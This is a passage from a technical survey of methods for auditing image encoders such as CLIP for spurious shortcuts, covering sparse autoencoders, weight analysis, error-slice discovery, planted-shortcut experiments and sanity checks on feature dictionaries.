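where vⱼ and x now stand for the feature's direction and the image after CLIP's final projection. Suppose a feature has a similarity of 0.25 to the class name, the whole image has a similarity of 0.30, and the feature and the image have a similarity of 0.9. The bracket is then 0.25 − 0.30 × 0.9 = −0.02. The feature resembles the class name, but it slightly lowers the score because the rest of the image matches the name better.

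The researchers tested the attributions on 50 pictures from each of 100 ImageNet classes. In the deletion test, they set the features' activations to zero in order of attribution, starting with the highest. In the insertion test, they started with every feature at zero and restored them in the same order. A good ranking should make the score fall fast in the deletion test and recover fast in the insertion test. On a large CLIP model, activation times gradient did better on both tests than the Logit Lens, activation alone or a random order.

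On other CLIP models, multiplying the Logit Lens score by the amount worked about as well for deletion but often less well for insertion. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients over several steps, was generally better when many features were removed, but it took about ten times as much computation with the ten steps used here. Ranking features by their amounts was unreliable. In two large models, the most active feature sometimes contributed nothing to the output or worked against it. An auditor who studies only the most active features could therefore spend time on ones that don't matter.

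Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues then used two flags to shorten the list:

- The alignment flag marks a feature that has a high attribution but a low labelling score for every expected concept.
- The outlier flag marks a feature whose attribution in a new image is more than three standard deviations above its average for reference images of the class.

For example, a feature for construction machinery should contribute little to the score for "crane" in photographs of the bird. If another photograph gets a large contribution from that feature, it probably shows a construction crane.

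The outlier flag can miss a common shortcut because it treats whatever is common in the reference images as normal. In the invented hospital, 400 of the 500 radiographs with a pneumothorax show a drain. Suppose the drain feature has an attribution of 1 when a drain is visible and 0 otherwise. Its average over the class is then 0.8 and its standard deviation is 0.4, so a drain in a patient without a pneumothorax is only (1 − 0.8)/0.4 = 0.5 standard deviations above average. Under the same assumption, a source tag in a fifth of the horse pictures would be 2 standard deviations above average, and only features present in fewer than 10% of the reference images could exceed 3. The alignment flag could catch the drain, as long as "chest drain" is not on the list of expected concepts.

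### What the flags found in CLIP

In a first search, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues compared the SAE features of a large CLIP model with the class names in ImageNet-21k, which has many more classes than the standard 1,000. They used each feature's activation as a rough proxy for its attribution. The features that matched no class name well included clip art, video-game graphics, US states, watermarks, car logos and the character "O" or "0". This is evidence that the model encodes these concepts, but it doesn't show that the model is faulty.

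Of the dictionary's 30,000 features, 17,455 were active on at least 20 pictures, and most of those had low clarity. Features that activated more strongly tended to be easier to interpret, with a correlation of 0.75 between activation strength and clarity. The features received 5,363 different labels, compared with fewer than 500 for principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions in data.

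For the outlier flag, the researchers used a fifth of the ImageNet training set and a mid-sized CLIP model. For each class, they took images of other things that scored nearly as high as real members of the class, and flagged features with unusually high attributions in those images. A person then reviewed the flagged features and identified more than 220 failure cases of four types. The last column of the table shows how much the AUC for separating real class members from the lookalikes improved with fuller class descriptions and several prompt templates.

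| Type of failure | Cases | Typical cause | Change in AUC with fuller prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with several meanings | 76 | "Crane" can mean a bird or a machine | +0.151 |
| Compound names | 78 | Part of a name such as "Egyptian cat" can match on its own | +0.055 |
| Text in the picture | 21 | Printed words or letters resemble the class name | +0.117 |
| Spurious correlations | 57 | Something that often accompanies the class appears without it | −0.005 |

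About two-thirds of the cases come from the class names rather than from what CLIP learned about pictures. Better wording helped with those cases but had no detectable effect on spurious correlations. The figure of 57 may overstate how much was discovered, because the researchers added 50 shortcuts from an earlier study to their test set, and it is unclear how many of the 57 were among them.

In the same study, linear classifiers trained on the image embeddings handled ambiguous names and printed text better than classification by class name, but were more vulnerable to spurious correlations. This vulnerability matters for hospitals, which often train such classifiers. In one such classifier for skin cancer, the method pointed to a reddish colour cast.

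All these results are limited because the SAE covered only the last layer and the labels came from another CLIP-type encoder, which may confuse the same words and have some of the same spurious associations.

### SITH: concepts in the weights

An SAE can't learn a feature for something its training images never show. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) presents SITH, which needs no images because it analyses the encoder's weights.

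Many CLIP models use a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and represents each patch as a vector. It also keeps a summary vector that eventually becomes the embedding. Components called attention heads copy information between these vectors. Each head's attention pattern, which depends on the image, determines which vectors the head copies from. Its value-output matrix W is fixed and determines which information the head copies and how the head transforms it.

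SITH splits this matrix by singular value decomposition, a standard technique that writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

In each part, the head reads direction uᵢ from its input and writes direction vᵢ to its output, with strength σᵢ. Each head in the model that Gentile and colleagues studied had 64 such parts. They analysed the 16 heads in each of the last four layers, which gives 4,096 output directions.

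The next step is to describe each direction in words. SITH projects it into CLIP's shared space and builds an approximation from the embeddings of words and phrases in ConceptNet, a large database of everyday concepts. It adds one phrase at a time. If r is the part of the direction not yet explained, the score of a candidate phrase γ is

score(γ) = r · γ + λ × (average similarity of γ to the phrases already chosen)

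The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards coherence. The phrases for one direction included "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". The phrases for another were "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards". Together, these suggest that the second direction represents pairs of things, which no single phrase would have made clear.

Choosing the phrases most similar to a direction produced coherent lists that approximated it poorly. Setting λ to zero gave good approximations, but a language model judged the lists less coherent. Values between 0.2 and 0.4 balanced coherence against accuracy of approximation. Even 50 phrases did not reproduce every direction exactly, perhaps because some directions also carry information that no phrase describes. Still, replacing the last layer's directions with their approximations barely changed the model's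 accuracy on several benchmarks, so the missing information can't have mattered much for those tasks.

The part of a direction that the phrases miss may matter more in an audit, because it could be the scanner noise that has no name. The coherence term is also designed to favour tidy lists, so an auditor should check how closely the phrases reproduce the direction before trusting them. Gentile and colleagues checked the descriptions against images by searching a collection of about 12 million for the closest matches to each direction. A vision-language model generally rated those images as fitting the descriptions.

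The weights show what a head can write, but not how often it does. A direction has no effect if the image lacks the matching input or if the head attends to other patches. SITH also leaves out the feed-forward layers, the other main component of a transformer. It is therefore best for listing candidates, which the auditor can test on images or, as Gentile and colleagues did, by editing the weights.

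### Concept circuits: used but rarely present

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on those feed-forward layers. These resemble SAEs, but where an SAE reproduces an activation, a cross-layer transcoder uses a sparse set of features to predict the outputs of a feed-forward layer and later ones from the first layer's input. Its weights therefore show how a feature in one layer can affect a feature in a later layer.

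The direct weight from feature s to feature t is the dot product of what s writes to the layers in between and what t responds to. Many of these weights are misleading, because two features can have a large weight between them but almost never be active together. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by the share of cases in which both features are active. They call the resulting map of connections between concepts a global concept circuit.

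A test on 50 ImageNet classes indicates that the map identifies features the models use. When the ten most important features for each class were set to their average values, CLIP's accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.22. With random features, it was 0.66. Choosing the ten by weight alone lowered accuracy only to 0.48, and choosing them by how often they were active together lowered it only to 0.50. The drop was smaller for an ordinary supervised transformer, from 0.70 to 0.44, and for DINO, an encoder trained on images without text, from 0.76 to 0.62.

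To find shortcuts, Chen and colleagues look for features that are strongly connected to a class but rarely active in pictures of that class. They reason that a feature the model relies on should normally be present when the class is. They count how often features occur together in pictures from three datasets, to reduce the influence of any one dataset's quirks. In a supervised transformer, this method linked graffiti to "freight car" and bird feeders to "hummingbird". An earlier study had found both shortcuts, which supports the method, but two examples are too few to tell how many shortcuts it would miss or how many false alarms it would raise.

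There are reasons to expect both false alarms and missed shortcuts from this rule. It looks for a large weight between features that rarely occur together, a pattern that Chen and colleagues describe as a source of misleading weights. It would also pass a common shortcut as legitimate. In the invented hospital, a strong drain feature would count as "causal" because it is strongly connected and often present. The auditor would need radiographs from elsewhere, mostly of patients not yet treated, for the drain to look suspicious.

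### Searching the outputs instead

A different approach leaves the network closed and looks for patterns in its mistakes. An error slice is a group of similar inputs on which a model does much worse than average. Formally, if ℓ is the error on one input, a group S is an error slice when

average ℓ in S − average ℓ overall > τ

for a chosen threshold τ. In the invented hospital, the patients with a pneumothorax and no drain are such a group, with an error rate 87.5 percentage points above average.

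*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two main ways to find groups of images with many errors. Domino and similar methods cluster image embeddings but don't explain the clusters. Other methods have a model tag each image, then look for combinations of tags with many errors. Tags are easier to understand, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and tags are poor at expressing relations such as one object partly hiding another.

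GH-ESD instead writes each possible weakness as a sentence. A language model proposes some from general knowledge, such as "bicycle at night", and derives others from descriptions of the dataset. A vision-language model then scores how well each object in the data fits the sentence, and GH-ESD checks whether errors increase as the fit improves. It keeps a sentence if the increase is steep enough in any part of the range of fit scores, which makes the test fairly lenient.

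To compare methods for finding slices, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark from more than 12,000 images of everyday scenes, roads and faces. Three researchers defined 42 kinds of error, and annotators spent 1,500 hours marking them. For object detection, GH-ESD scored 0.73 on a measure of how many of a slice's ten top-ranked items are correct, compared with 0.63 for the best alternative. Real audits are probably harder, because the benchmark replaces all errors outside the defined slices with correct answers, which removes unrelated mistakes that could interfere with the search.

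As with the firemen and the fire trucks, slice discovery needs counterexamples. If every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain and nobody else did, the drain detector would make no errors for slice discovery to group. Attribution could still show that it relied on a drain feature. But an SAE trained only on those radiographs might merge the drain and the disease into one feature, since they would always appear together. The SAE would need a wider set of images to learn the difference.

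Another option is to generate the missing images. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) does this for classifiers that reveal only their output probabilities. A language model writes a short description, an image generator draws it, and the classifier returns its probability for the class under study. The language model then revises the description to raise the probability, and the program records words that repeatedly produce high probabilities. The method needs neither the training data nor the weights, but it can find only concepts that the language model can describe and the image generator can draw.

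### SPELUNKA: when there are no errors to count

Image search poses a different problem for slice discovery, because results can all be correct and still be biased. In a collection of portraits, every result for "person" is correct, but the search can still favour some people over others. SPELUNKA, from Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), compares the top results with the whole collection to find this kind of bias.

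A captioning model first describes every image. A language model extracts objects and descriptions from the captions, and a clustering step merges synonyms such as "TV" and "television". The encoder under audit then ranks the images for a query. For each item e, SPELUNKA computes

Δ(e) = (share of top results that mention e) − (share of all images that mention e)

It repeats the calculation on 1,000 resampled versions of the data and keeps the items whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero. Parent and colleagues generally also required a difference of at least five percentage points.

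For the query "person" on FairFace, a collection of face photographs, the encoder AIMv2 favoured Asian women by 18.7 points, Asian men by 16.9 and smiling people by 12.3. The researchers repeated the query on a second collection, UTKFace, to see whether such differences came from the encoders or from the pictures. Across several encoders, 14 of 15 differences had the same sign in both collections, although some were much smaller in the second. This suggests that most of the differences come from the encoders.

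The captioning model may have biases of its own. Parent and colleagues showed that this need not matter for the direction of the result. If the captioner mentions an item in a share α of the images that contain it and a share β of those that don't, then on average

observed Δ = (α − β) × true Δ

Suppose the captioner mentions a smile for 60% of smiling people and 10% of others. A true difference of 20 points would appear as 10 points, but with the correct sign. If the captioner never mentions something, the rates α and β are both zero and the difference disappears. SPELUNKA shares this weakness with BEE.

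The argument also depends on α and β being the same for the top results as for the rest. They might differ if the captioner and the encoder learned from similar web data. For instance, both might respond best to obvious, posed smiles. The captioner would then mention smiles more often among the top results even if smiling were no more common there. Checking a second collection with the same captioner wouldn't rule this out. The researchers got similar results with two other captioning models, which makes the problem less likely.

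Parent and colleagues also tested whether the items SPELUNKA found could predict which images would rank in the top 5% for a query. With 16 items per query, the average AUC was 0.93 across four datasets, better than adapted versions of Domino and two other methods. With only two items, the AUC for "jewelry" was 0.56, which is close to chance and below one competing method's 0.63. A high AUC shows that the items are related to the ranking, but not that the relation is a fault. Ranking rings highly for "jewelry" may be correct, for example, but ranking smiling people highly for "good person" is a fault because a photograph can't show whether someone is good.

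## How often a planted shortcut is found

Researchers plant shortcuts to count what an audit misses, because the audit's list of suspected concepts doesn't include the misses. They add a feature to the training images of one class, confirm that the trained network relies on it, and check whether the audit method detects it. Few studies report a method's recall (the share of the shortcuts present that it finds) or its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless candidates that it wrongly flags).

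### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) reported the founding experiment, which had a largely negative result, in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to judge a child's stage of development from a hand radiograph, grade arthritis from a knee radiograph and recognise ten breeds of dog. They planted one of three signals in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blur over the background. In the hand radiographs, the signal marked children who had not reached puberty.

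To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they took images that lacked it and that the network had assigned to other classes, added the signal, and measured the share of answers that changed to the marked class, which they called the spurious score. A score of 0.85 means that adding the tag makes the network answer "pre-puberty" for 85 of 100 such radiographs. They classified networks above 0.85 as spurious and networks below 0.1 for every class and all three signals as normal. Many real shortcuts have weaker effects, so these planted ones should have been relatively easy to find.

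The researchers tested four kinds of heatmap, TCAV, and influence functions, which estimate how much each training image affected the result for a given test image. They compared the explanations in three ways:

- The known-signal measure uses images with the signal. It compares the spurious network's explanation with an ideal one that highlights only the signal, so a high score is good.
- The unknown-signal measure uses images without the signal. It compares the explanations from a spurious and a normal network. A high score is bad, because nothing in the explanation would alert an auditor.
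- The false-alarm measure makes the same comparison on images with the signal. A high score is again bad, because the normal network would look as if it relied on the signal too.

The heatmap score is a standard measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for hand radiographs. Guided Backprop, one of the four heatmap methods, has its own columns because its scores were often very different from those of the other three.

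| Measure | Tag, three methods | Tag, Guided Backprop | Blur, three methods | Blur, Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Unknown signal | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

The heatmaps located the tag fairly well but mostly missed the blur. The measure may exaggerate how badly they missed it, because the ideal map highlights the whole background and a network may need only part of it. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) saw something similar in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* when they planted a black circle, like the view through a microscope, in pictures of skin lesions. The networks responded mainly to the circle's border, so the heatmaps overlapped poorly with the full area.

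False alarms were common. On the dog photographs, Adebayo and colleagues also compared the ideal map of the tag with heatmaps from the normal networks, which ignored the tag. The simplest heatmap method scored 0.76 for these networks and 0.71 for the networks that relied on the tag, so someone looking at the maps would have suspected both groups of relying on it.

The unknown-signal scores are harder to interpret. Scores of 0.35–0.39 indicate weak similarity by the researchers' own rule of thumb, so the maps from spurious and normal networks did differ. The researchers still concluded that the maps failed to reveal the problem. That could be right, because a map can change without pointing to a tag that isn't in the picture. But two normal networks trained from different random starting weights would also produce somewhat different maps, and the measure has no baseline for that difference.

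The results were clearer for TCAV, which was tested with concepts that included the planted signals and parts of the hand that radiologists examine, such as the wrist and finger joints. Its scores differed significantly between spurious and normal networks when the concepts included the tag or the stripes, but not when they included blur. With only the anatomical concepts, the scores did not differ significantly for any signal. TCAV also raised no false alarms, so it was reliable for visible signals that auditors had thought to test.

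Influence functions did respond to all three signals. When a test image had the signal, more of the top-ranked training images also had it for a spurious network than for a normal one. To use this, an auditor must choose a test image with the signal and notice what the top-ranked training images have in common.

Adebayo and colleagues also checked the first step of ACE, which cuts images into segments. The later steps cluster these segments, so they can't recover a shortcut that never gets its own. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

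### What 200 people made of the explanations

The second part of the study tested whether people could use the explanations. The 200 participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only one of the two groups about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Spurious model, uninformed | Spurious model, informed | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed |
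|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

No method led uninformed participants to reject the spurious model. Each method did make them more cautious, lowering the median from 4 to 3. With influence functions, however, the normal model also got a 3, so that caution was not specific to the spurious model.

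Among informed participants, only those who saw TCAV scores rejected the spurious model. TCAV gives a score for a named signal, so these participants could directly check the signal they had in mind. With a heatmap, they had to judge for themselves whether a highlighted patch mattered.

These participants were not professional auditors. Only 51 were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 99 had little or no familiarity with the field. Specialists with more time might do better, but the study gives no reason to expect an untrained user, such as a hospital manager, to spot a shortcut from a heatmap.

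### Is the "unknown" condition too strict?

"Unknown" has two meanings in this study. In the user experiment, it means that nobody told the participants about the signal. In the measures, it means that the images being explained do not contain the signal. The second condition is stricter than in many real audits, because an auditor with a sample of the training images will probably have some that show the shortcut. If a tag appears on a fifth of the images in a class and the auditor looks at 20 random images from that class, the chance of seeing at least one tag is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%.

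That auditor is closer to the known-signal condition, where heatmaps located the tag fairly well. SpRAy found the source tag on horse pictures by clustering heatmaps of pictures that included it. But the auditor must still realise that the tag is a problem, and the false-alarm results show that a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network relies on it. Having the right images barely helps with blur.

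The strict condition is realistic for someone who downloads an encoder without its training data and tests it on images from elsewhere. A hospital that doesn't use the tag could examine thousands of its own radiographs without ever seeing it. The shortcut might do little harm there until the hospital received images from a clinic that uses the tag.

If the training images are available, an auditor may be able to find a shortcut even when the test image lacks it. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows after adding a red square to the training pictures of sheep. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one such picture, an ordinary heatmap highlighted the sheep, which didn't explain the mistake. Bacha and George instead found the training images that most influenced the result,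 then computed which pixels in those images mattered. The images showed sheep with red squares, and the pixel maps highlighted the squares.

This suggests that Adebayo and colleagues underestimated influence functions in the unknown condition. Their measure counted only how many of the top-ranked training images shared the test image's class, so it couldn't detect a tag on those images. A person looking at the images might have noticed the tag. But a bright red square is easy to spot, and the search would have shown nothing obvious if the shortcut had been a faint blur.

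### Differences that a classifier can see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, criticised the measures used by Adebayo and colleagues and proposed a new one. To check the old measures, they simulated a perfect heatmap method, which highlighted a planted stripe whenever a network's reliance on it should show, and a useless method that produced random noise. The unknown-signal measure, where lower is better, hardly distinguished the two, giving the perfect method 0.991 and the noise 0.996. The test used simple drawings of hearts and ovals, so the problem may be less severe with radiographs.

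Their own measure, the Explainer Divergence Score, is based on how well a trained classifier can tell from an explanation which kind of network produced it. The planted signals were a small square, a stripe, and random noise over the whole picture. For each signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each kind. The score is the classifier's accuracy on that test, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

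The next table gives the scores for two collections of computer-drawn shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes.

| Explanation | dSprites: square | dSprites: stripe | dSprites: noise | 3dshapes: square | 3dshapes: stripe | 3dshapes: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 0.799 | 0.831 | 0.717 | 1.00 | 0.996 | 0.987 |
| Influential training images | 0.887 | 0.881 | 0.795 | 0.675 | 0.867 | 0.703 |
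| Concept extraction | 0.715 | 0.707 | 0.744 | 0.595 | 0.720 | 0.569 |

All scores were above chance. Concept extraction, which predicts a short list of named concepts from a network's activations, was the weakest method in every case except noise on dSprites. It did best on images that contained the signal. Its output also contains much less information than a heatmap with a value for every pixel.

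Even for 3dshapes images that lacked the signal and belonged to an unrelated class, the classifier identified the type of network from the heatmap at least 98% of the time. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign that a person could use to tell the networks apart. Learning a shortcut for one class apparently changed how the network processed images from other classes.

These results are compatible with the user study, because heatmaps can carry information about a shortcut that people can't see. This information is hard to use because the classifiers learned from 140 networks whose status was known, and each dealt with only one type of signal. A hospital has one network and doesn't know what to look for. To build such a classifier, it would have to guess the shortcut and plant it in dozens of networks. If it had a good guess, it could just add the suspected tag to some radiographs and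 count how many of its network's answers changed.

### Recall and false alarms in newer tests

That simpler approach, editing the images and watching the output, has produced some of the clearest figures. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, planted four shortcuts in small photographs of cats and dogs: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each agreed with the correct label 95% of the time. Alavi's method, PEEL, changes one candidate feature at a time and checks whether this shifts the classifier's score more than harmless edits do. Given a hand-written list of candidates, PEEL found all four shortcuts in each of five training runs.

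The list included the planted shortcuts, so this 100% recall applies only to shortcuts that someone has already suspected. PEEL can also flag a legitimate feature. In a test with bird photographs, it flagged an edit that replaced the bird with one from the other class, because this edit also changes the score. An audit of the edited images then rejected this candidate.

Recall can depend on how the auditor measures the effect of an edit. In a further experiment, Alavi trained classifiers with eight shortcuts that all pointed to the same answer. Counting only the edits that changed the answer revealed no shortcuts in three of five runs, because the other seven shortcuts kept the answer the same when one was edited. Measuring the change in the score revealed all eight. In a hospital, a drain, a heart-monitor lead and the patient's position might all point to the same diagnosis, so removing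 only the drain might not change the answer even if the detector relied on it.

Another version of the method generates its own list of hypotheses. A vision-language model describes two groups of images, those the classifier gets wrong or is unsure about and those it confidently gets right, and a language model turns the differences into hypotheses. Alavi fixed two scoring rules in advance. The method named the known shortcut on four of five datasets under the lenient rule and on two of five under the strict one. Most of the gap came from trivial differences such as plurals, so the lenient figure is probably closer to the truth.

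The method initially gave false alarms in 10 of Alavi's 30 placebo tests. These tests used the same type of edit but left the suspected feature unchanged, for example by swapping one background for another of the same kind. The method tests images on which the classifier is unusually confident or unsure, and almost any large edit will move those scores. Using placebo edits as the baseline instead of small pixel changes reduced the false alarms to zero. Alavi made this correction after seeing the failures, so it needs a test on new data.

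A method with a false-alarm rate of one in three would be of little use on a long list of mostly harmless candidates. Suppose the list has 5 real shortcuts and 100 harmless features. With 80% recall, the method would flag 4 of the shortcuts and about 33 of the harmless features, so only about one flag in nine would be correct.

Some papers report recall over images rather than over shortcuts. *S²COPE* (2026) examined a collection of skin photographs in which coloured calibration patches often appear next to benign lesions. Without being given the names of any artifacts, its program produced concepts such as "orange circular marker". A filter based on these concepts identified images with patches at 95.5% precision and 83.4% recall. The result is useful for cleaning a dataset, but it covers a single shortcut that was already known, and the researchers used patch labels to choose which groups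 of concepts to filter on.

Pahde and colleagues planted three shortcuts in medical images: the microscope circle, a timestamp on images of the gut, and extra brightness in chest radiographs. They found each shortcut with at least one of their methods, but the choice of method mattered. The timestamp did not clearly stand out when they looked for unusual concepts, perhaps because the network used it so heavily that it was no longer unusual. The brightness was unclear on a map of the network's concepts but easy to see when they clustered heatmaps with SpRAy. Pahde and colleagues could recognise success because they knew what they had planted. An auditor without that knowledge would also have to investigate every other unusual cluster.

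Few tests of SAE-based discovery report recall on planted shortcuts. The closest evidence comes from methods that trace connections between a network's features and look for shortcuts known from earlier research. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) covers seven ImageNet classes with known shortcuts and reports that its method consistently found the responsible feature. However, the researchers examined only one picture per class, chose pictures they knew contained the shortcut, and looked for the feature behind it. Neither this study nor the two examples from Chen and colleagues give a recall figure.

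One reason to expect failures is that SAEs can mix correlated features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. When two features tended to occur together, the SAE mixed part of one into the direction for the other, but it did not do this when they were independent. The paper traces such errors to allowing the wrong number of active features. An SAE could therefore partly merge a drain with pneumothorax even if the two did not always appear together. These were toy models, so the results don't show how often this happens in an image encoder.

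### Signals nobody can see

Every method that ends with a person looking at pictures has trouble with shortcuts that leave no visible mark. Cameras and software leave many invisible traces. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and its settings affect which detail is lost. Sharpening, resizing, the lens and the exposure also subtly alter the pixels.

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Invisible Shortcuts* that image encoders pick up these traces because the traces help to predict what is in a picture. In a large web collection, for instance, football photographs tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, so an encoder that detects the focal length has a clue to the subject.

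Linear probes tested whether an encoder encodes a trace, such as one left by compression, and a separate measure tested whether the trace interferes with recognition. The second measure uses a classifier that labels a test image according to the most similar training images. In the first run, training images of the correct class have the same compression as the test image, and all the others have a different compression. The second run reverses this. If the encoder ignores compression, accuracy is the same in both runs. A large gap means the encoder treats similarly compressed images as similar in content.

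To test their explanation, Stojnić and colleagues planted compression as a shortcut in ImageNet. They defined 22 combinations of compression settings, assigned one to each class, and applied it to a chosen share of that class's images. The remaining images got random settings. As the share increased, probes read the compression more accurately and the gap between the two runs grew. When compression was unrelated to class, the probes performed close to chance.

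When the link between class and compression setting was strong, accuracy fell on ordinary photographs but rose on test images whose compression followed the same rule as the training images. An auditor whose test set came from the same source as the training images would therefore see an apparently better classifier. When every image had its class's setting, the embeddings of two example classes were almost completely mixed together and grouped by compression instead.

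The same networks also became better at encoding traces of resizing, camera make and aperture, which the researchers had not planted. This could help an auditor, because a network that is sensitive to one trace may also be sensitive to others.

The natural links are much weaker than most of the planted ones. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association), the link between compression and class was 0.047 in standard ImageNet and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k. Encoders trained on the larger set were more sensitive to the traces, but the two datasets also differ in other ways. A better comparison used three sets of 6.4 million web images each, in which the association between camera settings and topic was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396. CLIP-type encoders trained on the set with the strongest association were consistently more affected by camera traces, and those trained on the set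 with the weakest tended to be less affected.

Compression traces are hard to find by inspection. They affect the whole picture, so a heatmap has no single spot to highlight. If an SAE learned a feature for a trace common in football photographs, its top images might all show football, and an auditor would label it "football". *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points to a similar problem in medicine, where networks can predict a patient's race from images in which experts see no sign of it.

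Generated test pictures can have the same problem. Stojnić and colleagues trained a network on synthetic pictures that all had the same high-quality compression settings. The network still encoded traces of compression and resizing about as well as one trained on ordinary ImageNet, which suggests that image generators reproduce these traces along with the subject. So if an auditor generates pictures of a peafowl with and without firemen, the two sets may also differ in such traces.

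An auditor can still test for an invisible trace by changing it directly, for example by saving the same radiographs at several compression levels and comparing the detector's scores. Image files often record the camera or scanner and its settings, so the auditor can also fit a probe for each recorded field. These tests only cover traces that someone thinks of or the file records.

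## Whether a discovered feature is a real concept

An SAE returns a full dictionary whether or not its directions match anything the encoder has learned. If an auditor finds a feature whose top images all show chest drains, that feature could mislead the auditor in four ways. A dictionary of random directions might contain a similar feature. The feature might vanish when someone retrains the SAE. It might fail to activate on some radiographs that do show a drain. Or its label might be wrong, for example if it responds to the pneumothorax being treated rather than to the drain.

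### Features that a random dictionary would also contain

A large dictionary will contain features that match almost any concept by chance. Suppose an auditor has 100 radiographs, 10 of which show a drain, and each of 30,000 features is active on 10 radiographs at random. The probability that a given feature is active on at least five of the ten radiographs with drains is about 0.07%, so about 20 features will match this well by chance. Testing those features on new radiographs would expose the chance matches. A subtler problem is that an encoder places similar pictures close together, so the pictures furthest along even a random direction may have something in common.

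Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well partly random SAEs do on the usual measures of quality. Working with two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, they compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds:

- With frozen directions, the dictionary stays random, but the SAE learns when to use each direction.
- With frozen activation patterns, random weights largely determine which inputs activate each feature, but the SAE learns the directions.
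- With soft-frozen directions, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at or above 0.8.

The table shows results for one SAE design on Gemma. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Probing measures how well the single best feature predicts a concept, such as the sentiment of a text, and a score of 0.5 is chance. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject, such as Paris, without altering others.

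| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen activation patterns | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen features were also almost as easy for a language model to describe as ordinary ones, scoring 0.88 against 0.90.

The soft-frozen result is less damaging than it looks. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that point, so training can still change it a lot. Ordinary SAEs also did significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. Training therefore helps, but a good score on these tests is weak evidence that any particular feature is real.

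For images, Korznikov and colleagues made only a visual comparison and computed no scores. They took SAEs trained on four layers of a CLIP model, made copies with random weights, and looked at the pictures that activated some of the rarer features. Some trained features in two of the layers showed clearer concepts, but many in the other two were ambiguous.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on images in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They trained SAEs on embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2, an encoder that learns from images without text. They compared the features with human labels for 312 attributes of birds and 80 kinds of everyday object. For each label, they found the best-matching features and computed an F1 score, which is high only if the features are active on most pictures with the label and few without it.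 Trained SAEs scored clearly higher than an untrained one.

Some popular measures failed the same check. The monosemanticity score, which measures how similar a feature's most activating images are, hardly distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. SemanticLens's clarity measure is based on a similar idea, so similar top images are not enough to show that training found a concept.

A further study seems to have accidentally tested nearly random dictionaries. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) examined the assumption behind SAEs that activations are sums of many nearly perpendicular directions, each corresponding to a concept people can understand. They trained three SAE designs on three encoders and three image collections. A language model described each feature, then used the description to predict where the feature would be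 active. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

For each encoder, the similarity between dictionary directions in the simplest SAE design was identical to four decimal places on all three collections. About half the features were active at once, which is far from sparse. Both results suggest that training had hardly moved the directions from a shared random start. These SAEs nevertheless scored between 0.15 and 0.35 and beat the top-k SAEs in all nine comparisons.

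Such a feature is a false alarm for an auditor, because it suggests that the encoder has a dedicated concept when it may not. An easy precaution is to repeat the whole audit on an untrained SAE of the same size and count the suspect features it produces.

### Features that vanish on retraining

Many different dictionaries can reproduce the same activations about equally well, and an SAE's random starting weights influence which one it learns. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured the effect by pairing each direction in one dictionary with a direction in another. If vᵢ is a direction in the first dictionary, v′ its partner in the second, and m the number of directions, then

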